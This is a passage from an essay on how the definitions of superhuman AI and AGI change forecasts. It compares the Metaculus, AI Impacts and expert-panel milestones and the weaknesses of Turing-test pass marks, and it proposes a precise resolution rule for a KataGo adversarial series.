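These cases don't establish a general rate. Only one of the three intervals has closed, and averaging only closed intervals would give too low a figure because the longest ones are still open. Two more intervals have closed, one in checkers after about 13 years (from Chinook's 1994 match) and one in limit hold'em after about 7 (from Polaris's 2008 win over professionals). Both closed because researchers solved the game or very nearly did, which nobody can do for Go. In no-limit hold'em, the interval was arguably zero,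 because the professionals who lost to Libratus were already trying to exploit it.

The interval also depends on effort. If developers stop working on a program after a famous win, or nobody pays people to attack it, the interval stays open even if it would have been easy to close.

### The same history, different dates

Suppose that in 1990 a forecaster predicted superhuman chess by 2000. The same judgement about the speed of progress could make her right or wrong, depending on what she meant by "superhuman". If she meant beating the world champion in a match, she was right with three years to spare. If she meant a higher rating than any human, she was six years too early. If she meant that human advice no longer helps, she was at least 15 years too early, and if she meant optimal play, it still hasn't happened.

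Forecasts of general AI leave even more open. One of the best-known questions, on the Metaculus website, which combines its users' predictions, asks when the first general AI system will exist. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the criteria for a prediction market. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it and with people, and try to tell which is which. It must also assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. Each task is within the ability of at least some humans, so the hard part is for one system to do them all.

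AI Impacts instead asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defines AGI as a machine that outperforms experts at the 90th percentile in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

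| Milestone | Who answered | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI | Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| HLMI | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI, 90th-percentile definition | The institute's panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| All occupations automatable | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |

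The institute's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, so a median without that condition would be later.

The two Metaculus questions show most clearly how a definition can change a forecast, since the same site collected the answers on the same day. The weaker version requires passing an easier Turing test and doing well on a school mathematics exam, among other things. Forecasters expect it to be met about three years earlier than the stronger version.

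### Is the Turing test really adversarial?

The word "adversarial" has a weaker meaning in the Metaculus question than in adversarial play. Judges must ask interesting and difficult questions meant to expose the machine, but they need not have practised against that particular system or know which tricks have worked on it before. A judge could try as hard as Lee Sedol did against AlphaGo and still miss a weakness that someone with a month to prepare would find.

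A pass mark can also hide such a weakness. In Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, which covers only that test, a system passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people taking part. In February 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast was December 2028.

Suppose ten judges compare a machine with five people. Even if four judges know a question that exposes the machine every time, it can still pass, provided that five of the other six rate it above at least one of the people. This pass mark measures performance over a panel of judges, so a system could meet it and still be easy to exploit.

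### Why definitions don't explain everything

The median date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the one for the institute's AGI, although HLMI is in most respects the harder target. HLMI includes physical tasks, covers every task instead of 90% of the work, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. Its definition is vaguer, however, about which workers the machines must outperform.

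The survey's two dates are even harder to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could take over every occupation. Yet the researchers' median for automating all occupations is 56 years later than their median for HLMI. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey's authors aren't sure why, though the definitions and the way the questions were asked may contribute. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer by decades, even when the milestone is no harder to reach.

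The people who answered also differ. Portfolio reports that the survey invitation went to 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and that the analysis covered 1,580 responses. Researchers at the top AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also nearly two years old by the time of the latest Metaculus figures. The forecast date for HLMI had moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so a newer survey might well give a date before 2042.

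Forecasters also change their minds while the definition stays the same. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033. By 26 October it was November 2030. That shift of more than two years is about two-thirds of the gap between the medians for the site's weak and full definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median was once 50 years away.

Some groups expect slower progress than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Being right about such a short period doesn't guarantee being right about 2050, but these results suggest that two groups could read the same definition and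 give quite different dates.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". As Jason Lee points out, the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction. The report is otherwise unusually careful about grading. Of its ten predictions from the year before, it graded two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

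A question about superhuman ability has to specify the same conditions as a claim of dominance (the task, the machine and its computation, the practice and help people get, and whether the machine may change). It also has to specify which people the machine must beat and, for work outside games, a limit on cost. It needs a number of games, a passing score, a deadline, someone to report the result, and a rule for what happens if nobody runs the test.

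Here is an example for Go:

> If anyone completes a series on these terms before 1 January 2029, will KataGo win at least 15 of its 20 games against every player?
>
> The organisers choose the newest official KataGo network on the first day of preparation and keep it unchanged until the last game. KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move. The five players are all at least 6 dan amateur, and two are from the world's top 50. Each gets a copy of the program for 90 days and may study it with any computer help, including trained adversaries, but must play the games unaided. Each player then plays 20 games on a 19×19 board, under Chinese rules and without a handicap, with two hours per player and alternating colours. Players earn $2,000 for each win, and they replay any game without a winner. The first completed series with public game records settles the question. If nobody completes one, the question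 is void.

The passing score applies to each player separately because a total could hide an exploit. If one player had a method that won half his games and the other four never won, KataGo would still be likely to win about 90 of the 100 games. Under the rule above, it would need at least 15 wins in 20 against him, and the chance of that is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 2\%$$

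Voiding the question if nobody runs the series keeps the forecast about KataGo. If the question resolved as "no" instead, a forecaster could give a low probability just because she doubted that anyone would pay for the series.

A similar rule would make the Turing test much more adversarial. Judges could practise with a fixed version of the system for 90 days, then each have many conversations with it or with a person. The system would have to pass with every judge instead of half of them.
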